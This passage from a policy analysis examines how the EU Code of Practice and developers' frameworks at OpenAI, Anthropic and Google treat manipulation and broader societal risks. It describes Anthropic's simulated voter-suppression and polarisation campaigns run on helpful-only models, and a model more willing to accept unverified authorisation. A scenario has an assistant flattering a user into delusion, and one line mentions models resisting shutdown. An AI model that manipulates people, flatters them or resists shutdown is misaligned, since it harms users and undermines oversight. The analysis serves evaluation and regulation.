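**Changes to institutions** are the hardest to test. A tester can ask a model for polling dates in all the EU's official languages and count the mistakes, or check whether it helps an official spy on opponents. But testers can't learn from a model's answers how many voters will ask it about an election, how many firms will replace staff with it, or whether three companies will end up controlling most of the market. The Code's list of background evidence is more useful here than its list of evaluations, because it includes market analyses, forecasts and interviews with experts. A developer could combine its sales figures with public data on which ministries, banks and newsrooms use its models, and ask what would happen if a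 model failed or was withdrawn.

Three of the Code's examples fit none of the four groups well. Testers can check a model for *privacy* risks by trying to extract personal data from it or by asking it to guess a writer's age or religion. Assessing *environmental* harm requires measuring electricity and water use, and most of the harm depends on how much people use the model. Risks to *non-human welfare* could come from the advice a model gives to farmers. Testers can read that advice, but its effect on animals depends on whether the farmers follow it.

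### What existing benchmarks cover

Companies often test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well popular benchmarks match the Code. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks these companies used: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, and the six benchmarks together contained 194,955 questions.

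The team turned the Code's list of risk sources into 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities or propensities each one tested, and a question could have several labels. Three language models labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, then labelled all the questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

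| Capability or propensity | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
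| Evading oversight; self-replication; automated AI research; colluding or clashing with other AI | 0 |

Two of the broad societal risks, false content and discrimination, have by far the most questions, but the details reported by Prandi and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. MMLU supplied most of the hallucination questions because the judge counted a test of factual knowledge as a test of hallucination. A student who gets a chemistry question wrong has not made anything up, and a model's exam score doesn't predict whether it will invent a court case in a long conversation. BBQ supplied 96 percent of the bias questions. It covers nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western point of view, and the team notes that it leaves gaps in combinations such as race and gender.

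Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent of the total, specifically test manipulation, persuasion or deception, and multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a model changes anyone's mind. When the labels were grouped under the four specified risks, harmful manipulation had 88.2 percent coverage, compared with 1.7 percent for CBRN weapons, 0.8 percent for cyber offence and 0.4 percent for loss of control, but the manipulation figure includes all the questions on hallucination and bias.

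Some of the other counts also need care. The judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as tests of hallucination. This is implausible for a set of academic questions and probably a labelling error. The tiny figure for CBRN weapons covers only these six benchmarks, not everything developers run. The team's survey of company documents lists a biosecurity test, SecureBio, that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but the final six don't include it.

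The study has no figures for most of the broad risks. None of its 22 categories concerns users' mental health, jobs, elections or the concentration of power, because the Code's list of sources describes models and not their effects on society. The team also left out one item on the Code's list, the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". A benchmark for that would be difficult to write, which may be why they omitted it.

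Vanschoren wrote his review for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to help decide which models should count as posing systemic risk. The review doesn't test any models itself, and relies on the Code's third draft. He counts cybersecurity among the mature fields of testing and places manipulation and loss of control at an early stage. His examples of manipulation tests include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money and no people take part.

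He also observes that the Code focuses more on security and misuse than most earlier safety research did, and less on content safety issues such as bias. Developers therefore have more benchmarks for some harms they may leave out of their assessments than for manipulation, which they must assess. A survey he cites found 144 safety datasets on topics such as bias, toxic content and flattery. Many cover only a narrow problem, and many use questions written by language models, which can make them unreliable. He recommends nothing specific for the broad risks, but two of his general proposals would help. He wants expert groups to replace outdated benchmarks regularly, and he wants safety tests to influence which models count as posing systemic risk, because he thinks a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable.

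The newest attempt to organise such evidence leaves out the broad risks. Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, that sorts 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks. They tested 18 models on the original questions, on reworded or reframed versions, and on versions set in invented workplace scenarios. The original questions don't count towards the final score because they may have been in a model's training data.

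Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Counting only each model's worst answer to a question, instead of its average, lowered scores by about 15 to 37 points. The scenarios raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 86 to 91 and lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 72 to 52, so a test without context can overstate or understate a model's safety.

In the dashboard's overview, seven of the nine companies did worst on manipulation out of the four risks. That result is uncertain, because manipulation was also the hardest risk to test this way. A human reviewer judged, from very small samples, that only half of the manipulation questions still tested the same harm after rewording, compared with about nine in ten for cyber offence and for CBRN weapons. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. A company,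 journalist or regulator could easily take a high grade as a sign of overall safety, although the index does not cover discrimination, wellbeing or jobs.

### Public mental health, step by step

Few benchmarks apply, so a developer that takes public mental health seriously has to design most of the assessment itself. For example, ten million people in the EU might use a general-purpose assistant with a long memory and a warm voice every week, some of them as a companion.

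To gather information on these risks, the Code lets developers draw on incident databases, published research, expert panels, and surveys or interviews that include vulnerable groups. A survey alone can't show that an AI assistant caused a harm. Suppose one finds that 30 percent of heavy users feel lonely, compared with 20 percent of light users. The assistant may have made people lonelier by taking the place of friends, lonely people may have turned to it for company, or something else, such as losing a job, could explain both. Asking the same people again a year later helps only a little, because their lives will have changed in other ways too. The survey is still useful for deciding whom to study and what to measure.

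The developer then decides whether the risk is systemic. The risk clearly grows with reach and could affect public health. It is again doubtful whether it meets the criterion of being specific to frontier capabilities, since people also became attached to much simpler chatbots. A developer could reasonably answer that memory, fluent speech and the ability to sustain months of conversation make attachment more likely, and that it would be rash to exclude the risk from the assessment before testing this.

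**Scenario.** A useful scenario describes each step from the model to the harm. For example, an isolated student talks to the assistant every night and comes to suspect that his neighbours are spying on him. The assistant learned in training that users prefer agreement, so it treats the suspicion as reasonable. He stops seeing friends, who would have contradicted him, and stops taking his medication. The same happens to a small share of the assistant's ten million users. This scenario involves no strategic distortion if nobody, including the model, is pursuing a goal. If training rewarded the model for keeping him talking, the developer should also assess the case as harmful manipulation, a risk it can't drop from its assessment.

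Evaluators can start by testing the model's behaviour. Clinicians can write characters with early signs of psychosis, depression or an eating disorder, and a second model can play them in conversations of a hundred exchanges or more. The developer then counts how often the assistant endorses a delusion and checks whether it does so more as the conversation goes on. The Code requires evaluations to match how people will use the model, so these tests should include its memory and the companion personalities that other businesses are likely to add.

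Testing the next link, from behaviour to harm, requires human participants. A developer could recruit 3,000 adults and assign them at random for eight weeks to the assistant, to a version without memory or warmth, or to no chatbot. It would measure loneliness and time spent with other people before and after. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end is an effect of the assistant. This holds only if the researchers compare the groups as assigned. Comparing participants who chatted for two hours a day with those who chatted for ten minutes would show only a correlation, because the participants chose how much to talk. Randomised trials often report both kinds of result side by side, and readers easily mistake the correlation for an effect of the assistant.

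An average can also hide serious harm. If 90 percent of participants improve by one point and 10 percent get worse by nine, the average change is zero. The developer should therefore name the vulnerable groups in advance and report results for each. The most informative trial would assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might harm them, which would be unethical, so evidence about this group will come mainly from simulated conversations.

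A trial of this size will probably miss rare but severe harms. If the assistant triggers a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, there will probably be no cases among 1,000 participants, but about 1,000 among ten million users. Monitoring after release might find them, but some users would have had an episode anyway. If the ordinary rate over the same period is one in 2,000, there will be about 5,000 unrelated cases among the same users, and the extra 1,000 will be hard to detect in incident reports. A staged release would help, because the developer could offer the memory feature to randomly chosen users first and compare reports of crises between users with and without it.

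Time is also a constraint, because the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, and the trial takes longer than that. A developer could run the trial on the previous model and then use simulated conversations to check that the new one behaves no worse, although this assumes that the simulations measure what made the previous model harmful or safe.

**Acceptance criterion.** Because public mental health isn't a specified risk, the developer may use criteria other than risk tiers. It could decide in advance that it will release the full version only if:

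- the assistant endorses a delusion in fewer than one in 200 replies in the long simulated conversations;
- the trial rules out a rise in loneliness of more than two points on a 100-point scale, for users as a whole and for each vulnerable group;
- people in a simulated crisis get a referral to human help in at least 99 percent of cases.

The exact numbers are debatable, but the trial should have to rule out a rise above the limit. If it only had to find "no significant effect", as a developer might prefer, a small trial would pass almost automatically. A trial of 100 young adults might find a one-point rise, with a margin of error from a four-point fall to a six-point rise. That result is not statistically significant, but the true rise could be three times the limit, so the assistant should fail. Requiring evidence of safety means a developer gains nothing by running a weak study.

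If the assistant fails, the developer can remove the memory feature for minors, retrain the model to disagree more often, or limit the length of sessions, and must then assess the risk again. Signatories with a consumer app can check the outcome in their own data, since the Code requires them to monitor their models in their products.

### What the Digital Services Act already requires

Platforms and search engines above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users already have to assess similar harms. Article 34 requires them to assess four categories of systemic risk, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* sets out:

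- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental wellbeing, which may include addictive behaviour.

These categories cover nearly all of the first three groups of harm in the Code and part of the fourth, but a platform can't drop a category on the grounds that an older or smaller service causes the same harm. It also doesn't have to show a significant impact on the EU market. Platforms must also look at how their own design contributes to the harms, especially the *recommender systems* that choose what each user sees. A social network has data that no model developer has, such as how many people saw a fake video of a candidate and whether its own software recommended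 it to them.

The law covers a language model only when a very large platform or search engine builds it in. It doesn't cover a companion app with three million users, which is too small, or a model that developers sell directly to banks or employers. Stand-alone chatbots are a borderline case. Hacker and his co-authors reported that the Commission was considering whether ChatGPT's search function should count as a very large service.

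The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a model is part of a large platform. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a platform that follows the Digital Services Act has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it works only if the platform's assessment includes the model. The authors' main example is Grok, xAI's model, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. An assessment of the model alone would miss how fast the images spread, and one limited to users' posts wouldn't show where they came from. The authors want a joint assessment that covers the platform, the model and the effects of combining them.

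### Whose risk is it?

Platforms and businesses that build on models know more than the developers about how the models are used, which is the best argument for leaving these harms to them. The same model may write a video game in one place and screen tenants in another, and its developer may know little about either use. Hugging Face made a version of this argument in December 2024, in comments on the Code's first draft. It expected most systemic harm to come from careless commercial deployment on an unprecedented scale, for example when an authority lets a model summarise people's histories and decide on their unemployment benefits. It also thought that persuasion and manipulation were "too context-dependent" to evaluate in the model. On this view, the developer should publish reliable information on the model's limits and leave the rest to independent researchers and the model's users.

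Civil society groups trace these harms to how developers train the model. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that omitting risks to fundamental rights from the main list could mislead developers about their duties. If a model ranks Turkish names lower, every recruitment product built on it may do the same. A small recruitment firm can filter the output, but it usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. The developer could also run a paired test once, which would save 500 such firms from each repeating it.

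The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The Hugging Face argument is right about scale and exposure, but weak on tendencies that appear in many settings, which a developer can easily test. The results from the open pipeline support both sides, because the setting changed the scores a great deal, but the developer is well placed to test many settings before release. For the most popular assistants, there is little division between the model developer and the app provider, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each make the model, run the app and have the data on its use. In these cases, assigning a chatbot's harms to the application leaves them with the same company, under a different law or none.

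In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, negotiators use an analogy to the Digital Services Act to support their demand that developers assess every systemic risk. The analogy is attractive as policy, but the Digital Services Act lists the risks, while the AI Act's definition requires each risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

That requirement could become stricter in practice. The chairs of the safety chapter suggested that the Commission announce it will enforce these duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Their statement is reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025). They were thinking of the growing number of models above the computing threshold, and the idea makes sense for those models. But for the leading assistants, it would let a developer ignore a mental health risk that is no greater per user than an older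 chatbot's, even if the assistant had a hundred times as many users. The Act's own explanation weighs against this limit, because in *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* systemic risk also depends on a model's reach, fairness and reliability.

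## What developers' own frameworks cover

Before EU law required it, several companies with frontier models had published frameworks listing the dangers they would test for. Critics who complain that developers "omit" manipulation could mean any of three things, and the right description varies by company and by year. The framework may not mention the risk, so the company has made no promise about it. It may name the risk without setting a threshold, so the company promises to look at the risk but not to act on any particular result. Or another team in the company may test for the risk and publish scores that can't hold back a release.

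### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category and committed not to deploy any model still rated "high" after safeguards. The threshold for "high" in persuasion was vague. A model reached it if it was about as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a whole country.

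For a while, OpenAI rated its models riskiest in persuasion. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o low in the other three risk categories and borderline medium in persuasion, because the model's texts on political topics had been more persuasive than human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons. By early 2025 OpenAI estimated that its reasoning models argued better than 80 to 90 percent of the people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, but it still rated them medium.

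The second version of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked. OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI instead addressed persuasion through its rules on how models should behave, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

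Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded a group to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that this was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that it ignored people for whom persuasion is especially dangerous, such as children or those under authoritarian governments.

The new criteria are reasonable for biological weapons but suit persuasion badly, partly because a stolen election might kill nobody and have no obvious monetary cost. Persuasion does fail the test of being instantaneous, and changes in opinion can be reversed, although an election result usually can't. The claim that persuasion isn't measurable is harder to defend, since OpenAI had been measuring it for more than a year.

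OpenAI also dropped its rule against release shortly before the rule might have applied. Under the 2023 scale, the company would at least have had to explain why models that beat champion debaters in the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues didn't qualify as "high".

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI restored manipulation as a risk category on 28 May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote this document to meet the EU's Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties, and it is the only one of the two frameworks that includes manipulation as a risk category.

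The definition begins with the Code's idea of "strategic distortion" but then departs from it. It mentions behaviour but not beliefs, although one of its examples is a campaign to manipulate public opinion. It leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, so it doesn't clearly cover the misled minister from the earlier example, and it doesn't mention long conversations or influence that people can't detect. All the examples are organised efforts, such as influence operations and election interference, in which people use the model as a tool. The opening words would cover a companion app that learns to make its users feel guilty, but none of the examples resemble that case.

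OpenAI probably chose this wording deliberately, because its definitions of CBRN and cyber risk follow the Code almost word for word and it could have copied the manipulation entry just as easily. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, copies that entry.

The framework's general definition of systemic risk also fits manipulation poorly. It covers severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, figures taken from the Californian law. The word "including" leaves room for other harms, but a team that used those figures as a guide would not classify a propaganda campaign as severe.

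OpenAI's framework has a table of three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. For manipulation it has only a paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the subject is new. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the missing tiers, since OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

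OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which limits the later steps of its assessment. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three risks, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. When it decides whether a model is acceptable, it reviews the tiers for each category, which it cannot do for manipulation.

A good tier for manipulation would be hard to write, even though data are available. In METR's template, a model reaches the tier for cyber offence if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. The obvious equivalent for manipulation is a model that shifts opinions as much as a trained canvasser does, but leading models already exceed that, according to measurements by Hackenburg and colleagues. The Code requires a tier above today's models, so a company would have to describe a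 level of persuasion that no person has and decide what to do when a model reached it.

OpenAI probably had no tiers for manipulation in May 2026, about ten months after the duty to set them began to apply. It describes the public document as the "publicly available summary" of its EU Safety and Security Framework, so the version that the AI Office receives may include such tiers. But the summary describes the method as unfinished, which would be misleading if a finished one existed.

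**Monitoring instead of testing.** OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best dealt with by measures like monitoring after release "rather than model evaluations before deployment". This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, money and distribution, which are not properties of the model. A company's investigators can also see real campaigns being run through its service that laboratory researchers could only guess at.

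The Code calls for both monitoring and evaluations, and OpenAI confuses their purposes. Monitoring here is a safeguard, a way to catch and ban people who misuse the model. An evaluation measures how dangerous the model would be if they weren't caught. A company needs that measurement to know how good its monitoring has to be.

Monitoring will also miss some campaigns because they look like ordinary marketing. OpenAI can see a user asking for fifty versions of a political message, but not which versions went out or whom they convinced. When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, it has monitoring data only on older models. The Code lets companies use this data, which is probably the best available evidence of how many people try to misuse a model, but the data can't show whether the new model is more persuasive.

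The example that OpenAI chose is also the one for which another company has built a test that it runs before release.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a voluntary framework and a separate one for regulators. The voluntary one dates from 2023, and its version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's transparency page, updated later that month, lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development, but not for manipulation.

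The other document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers, and only Tier 2 has mattered for manipulation so far.

Anthropic tests its models with a simulated influence campaign. It introduced the test in April 2026 in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on that model's tests. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the test, the model gets tools for posting on imitation social media platforms, where it meets moderators and people who push back. It has to run the whole campaign rather than write single posts. In one scenario it tries to discourage a particular candidate's supporters from voting, using accounts that pretend to be ordinary citizens. In the other it looks for divisions within a country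 and writes emotional messages to deepen them. The score is the share of 70 success criteria that the model meets.

Anthropic runs the test on a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had most of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This measures what the model could do if someone got round its safeguards. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Mythos Preview scored 59.5 percent on voter suppression, compared with 54.4 percent for the older Opus 4.6, and 42.1 percent on polarisation, compared with 33.7 percent. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed a person to direct most of the work, particularly in managing fake identities and coordinating posts, and outside evaluators agreed. The fully trained model refused both tasks from the start.

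Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did not reach Tier 2 either, according to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a third-party summary. By September the result was less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, puts the helpful-only variant within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated rather than human and the test appears "saturated", meaning that scores are now too high for it to distinguish between models.

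Both reasons are sound. Simulated targets make the score unreliable in either direction, since real people might be harder or easier to influence, while saturation means that the test can no longer show that a model is safely below the threshold. A company that can't rule out a dangerous level must either treat the model as having reached it or build a better test. OpenAI writes that, under its own framework, it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The Code's safety margin for weak tests also favours this cautious approach.

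Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use, which may have been the right decision because the public can't use the helpful-only variant. But the case for release depends on how reliably the trained model refuses, and Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to go along with human misuse and to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't check.

The simulated campaign measures whether a model can organise an operation, while DeepMind's trials with volunteers measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind. A model could do well on one and poorly on the other. Neither company has published a test that combines the two, for example by showing real participants the posts from a simulated campaign.

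### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation on 22 September 2025, in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company calls it a *critical capability level*, meaning a level at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative said the company had built "a new suite of evaluations" for it, including tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

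The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The table compares this with the Code's definition and OpenAI's.

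| | The Code | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Behaviour or beliefs | Behaviour; public opinion in an example | Beliefs and behaviour |
| Who is affected | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not stated; the examples concern the public | People in "identified high stakes contexts" |
| Means | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting | Examples only: influence operations, election interference, other campaigns | Interactions with the model |
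| Who manipulates | Unclear, because of "enabling" | In the examples, people using a model | People misusing a model |
| Threshold | Measurable tiers | None published | One level, marked exploratory |

Google's definition specifies what to compare the model with, which the Code leaves open. Google explains in a footnote that "additional" harm means harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI, so a new model can't be judged harmless merely because last year's model was nearly as manipulative.

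The comparison changes if a model does reach the level. Google then weighs the remaining risk before release, partly by considering whether other companies' public models have the same capability with weaker safeguards. If they do, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer follows it, they can all release manipulative models, each judging that its own release adds little.

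The definition is also narrower than the Code's in some respects. It covers only misuse, which the framework describes as harm by "threat actors". A company that tunes its companion app to keep lonely people talking isn't a threat actor in the usual sense. A model that manipulates people without being instructed to might fall under Google's separate domain for misalignment, but the levels in that domain concern the loss of human control and the automation of AI research. The phrase "interactions with the model" also seems to exclude leaflets and posts that a model writes and other people read.

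Google set only one level for manipulation. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced a lower type of threshold, the *tracked capability level*, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google applied it to CBRN weapons and to a model's ability to evade oversight, but not to manipulation. A model that reaches no level in any domain counts as acceptable by definition, so Google's decision on manipulation depends entirely on one threshold, which the company describes as provisional.

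Google's published critical level can't be measured as written, because the framework puts no number on "substantially" or "severe". In practice, Google relies on *alert thresholds*, which are test results that warn it that a model may be near a critical level. The Gemini 3 Pro decision described earlier rested on one of these. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too sensitive, but a company under pressure to release a model would also want to do it, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which reason applied.

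Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that greatly assists cyberattacks. It decided against anything stricter, reasoning that harm from manipulation builds up slowly and that society can defend itself. The first assumption is reasonable for gradual changes in opinion but not for the last week of an election campaign. The second is also doubtful, because participants in the 2026 trials could hardly tell a model's true claims from its false ones.

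Despite these faults, Google's framework sets a threshold for manipulation. Once a model reaches it, Google must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve that case before release. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomed that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had not written a separate document for regulators. The researcher also criticised the framework for leaving decisions to internal judgement with little outside accountability, and for not explaining who can block a release.

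### Other developers

The table below adds five more companies. For Meta and xAI, it uses the versions that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared with the Code in November 2025. The Microsoft and Amazon documents date from February 2025, five months before the Code, so they show what those companies chose to cover before EU law required more.

| Developer and framework | Manipulation named | Threshold set | Manipulation results published | Broad societal risks in framework |
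|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | No | Persuasion scores under the 2023 framework | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Yes | Yes, including a Tier 2 | Yes, simulated campaigns | No, but tested separately |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, one exploratory level | Yes, for Gemini 3 Pro | No, left to other policies |
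| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | No | No | None under the framework | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Not as a risk category | No | A persuasion game between AI models, in the Grok 4 model card | No |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | No | No | None under the framework | No |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | No | No | None under the framework | No |
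| Mistral AI | No framework published by the end of 2025 | – | – | – |

Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have similar lists, to which Microsoft adds autonomy, Amazon adds automated AI research, and xAI adds loss of control. All four companies omit manipulation. Mistral promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a framework.

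Meta is the only one of the five that has not signed the Code. If the other four offer a covered model, the framework they send the AI Office must address manipulation. xAI published the framework listed in the table about three weeks after it signed, so a public document does not reliably show what a company has told the regulator.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe a process for finding further systemic risks, and all three have ended up with roughly the four that the Code specifies. Google lists automated AI research and misalignment in place of loss of control. None of the three has publicly added any of the broader societal risks that the Code gives as examples, such as discrimination, harm to mental health or false content. Their confidential Model Reports may explain why.

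The companies do test for some of these harms elsewhere. Anthropic's September card reports on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political even-handedness, social bias and election integrity. An earlier card, for Opus 5, introduced a set of long conversations about elections, and Anthropic reported that the model gave fewer failed and borderline answers in them than its predecessor. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

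Developers can use such tests to retrain a model before release, but the tests have no published limit that a model must not cross. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic reported the result, noted that safety instructions in its own app improved the model's answers, and released the model. A business that builds on the model without those instructions does not get that improvement. The decline may have been too small to matter, but no rule set in advance required Anthropic to show that it was.

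A risk without a threshold can therefore get more attention than one with a threshold, though someone who read only the frameworks would assume the opposite. Anthropic published results on eating disorders, which no framework covers, while OpenAI's framework names manipulation but gives no way to measure it.

### How much of this is due to EU law

The order of events suggests that the Code had a strong influence, though not everywhere.

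| Date | EU law | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | | OpenAI begins to track persuasion |
| November 2024 | First draft of the Code makes persuasion and manipulation mandatory | |
| March 2025 | Third draft keeps manipulation mandatory | |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion |
| July 2025 | Final Code | |
| August 2025 | Duties begin to apply | |
| September 2025 | | Google adds a manipulation threshold |
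| December 2025 | | Anthropic announces its compliance framework without mentioning manipulation |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic reports its first simulated influence campaigns |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI names manipulation in its framework for regulators |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic's website lists manipulation in its compliance framework |
| August 2026 | Enforcement begins | |

Anthropic and OpenAI provide the best evidence because each has both a voluntary framework and one written to comply with the law. Neither company's voluntary framework has a threshold for manipulation, while both compliance frameworks name it. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practices should be, even where these differ from legal requirements, so it could have included a manipulation threshold there if it had come to regard one as best practice.

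California's law can't account for the difference. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, property damage and certain dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's December 2025 post about the law, which introduced the company's compliance framework, listed risks from cyber offence to loss of control but not manipulation. Anthropic's transparency page included manipulation by early June 2026. Either the company added it in between, or it had thought the subject irrelevant to a Californian audience. Both explanations point to the Code as the source. The simulated campaign also follows the Code, examining influence through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, the same three means in the same words.

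It is less clear whether the Code prompted Google's threshold, which appeared ten weeks after the final Code and uses the same label, "harmful manipulation". Google attributed the update to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practices. It also wrote its own definition and put the threshold in its main framework rather than a separate compliance document. DeepMind's researchers had already been studying manipulation for some time. The Code may have affected the timing and the name more than the decision to look at the risk.

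Companies' frameworks probably influenced the Code as well. OpenAI was already tracking persuasion eleven months before the first draft, and the drafters took companies' established practice into account when they chose the risks. Companies can abandon voluntary commitments when their view of a risk changes. OpenAI, one of the first companies to commit to tracking persuasion, later gave up that commitment, but the draft didn't change, and the law preserved it.

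The Code has been less successful at getting companies to set thresholds. OpenAI had no published tiers for manipulation two months before enforcement began, and Google's single level would be hard for an outsider to apply. Anthropic has tiers, but its test stopped producing clear results within five months of its introduction.

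## What the AI Office itself tests

Companies themselves run most of the tests that matter under the Code, as Google DeepMind did with its volunteers and Anthropic with its simulated influence campaigns. The Code also requires them to bring in outside evaluators. The AI Act has let the AI Office test models itself since 2 August 2026, and the Office has hired contractors to prepare the tools. As of early December, it does not appear to have published results from any test of its own, on manipulation or any other risk.

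### Three kinds of tester

| Tester | Who chooses the method | When it tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Before release, with lighter tests afterwards | The AI Office, and the public if the company publishes them |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, within the access and time that the developer allows | Before release, unless an exception applies | The developer and the AI Office |
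| AI Office | The Office or experts it appoints | When the conditions in the Act hold, probably after release | The Office, and the developer if the Commission moves to fine it |

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires Signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. This does not apply if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

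The second exception is more likely to apply to manipulation than to hacking. Many firms can run hacking challenges, but few have recruited thousands of people for a persuasion trial, which takes weeks to design and run. A company that starts looking shortly before release could honestly fail to find anyone to run one. It might instead hire a group for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming is quicker but can't measure efficacy.

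Developers also decide which outside evaluators get access. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that its chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators days later. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but she objects to relying on companies' good faith for work that regulators ought to do.

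### What Articles 91 to 93 allow

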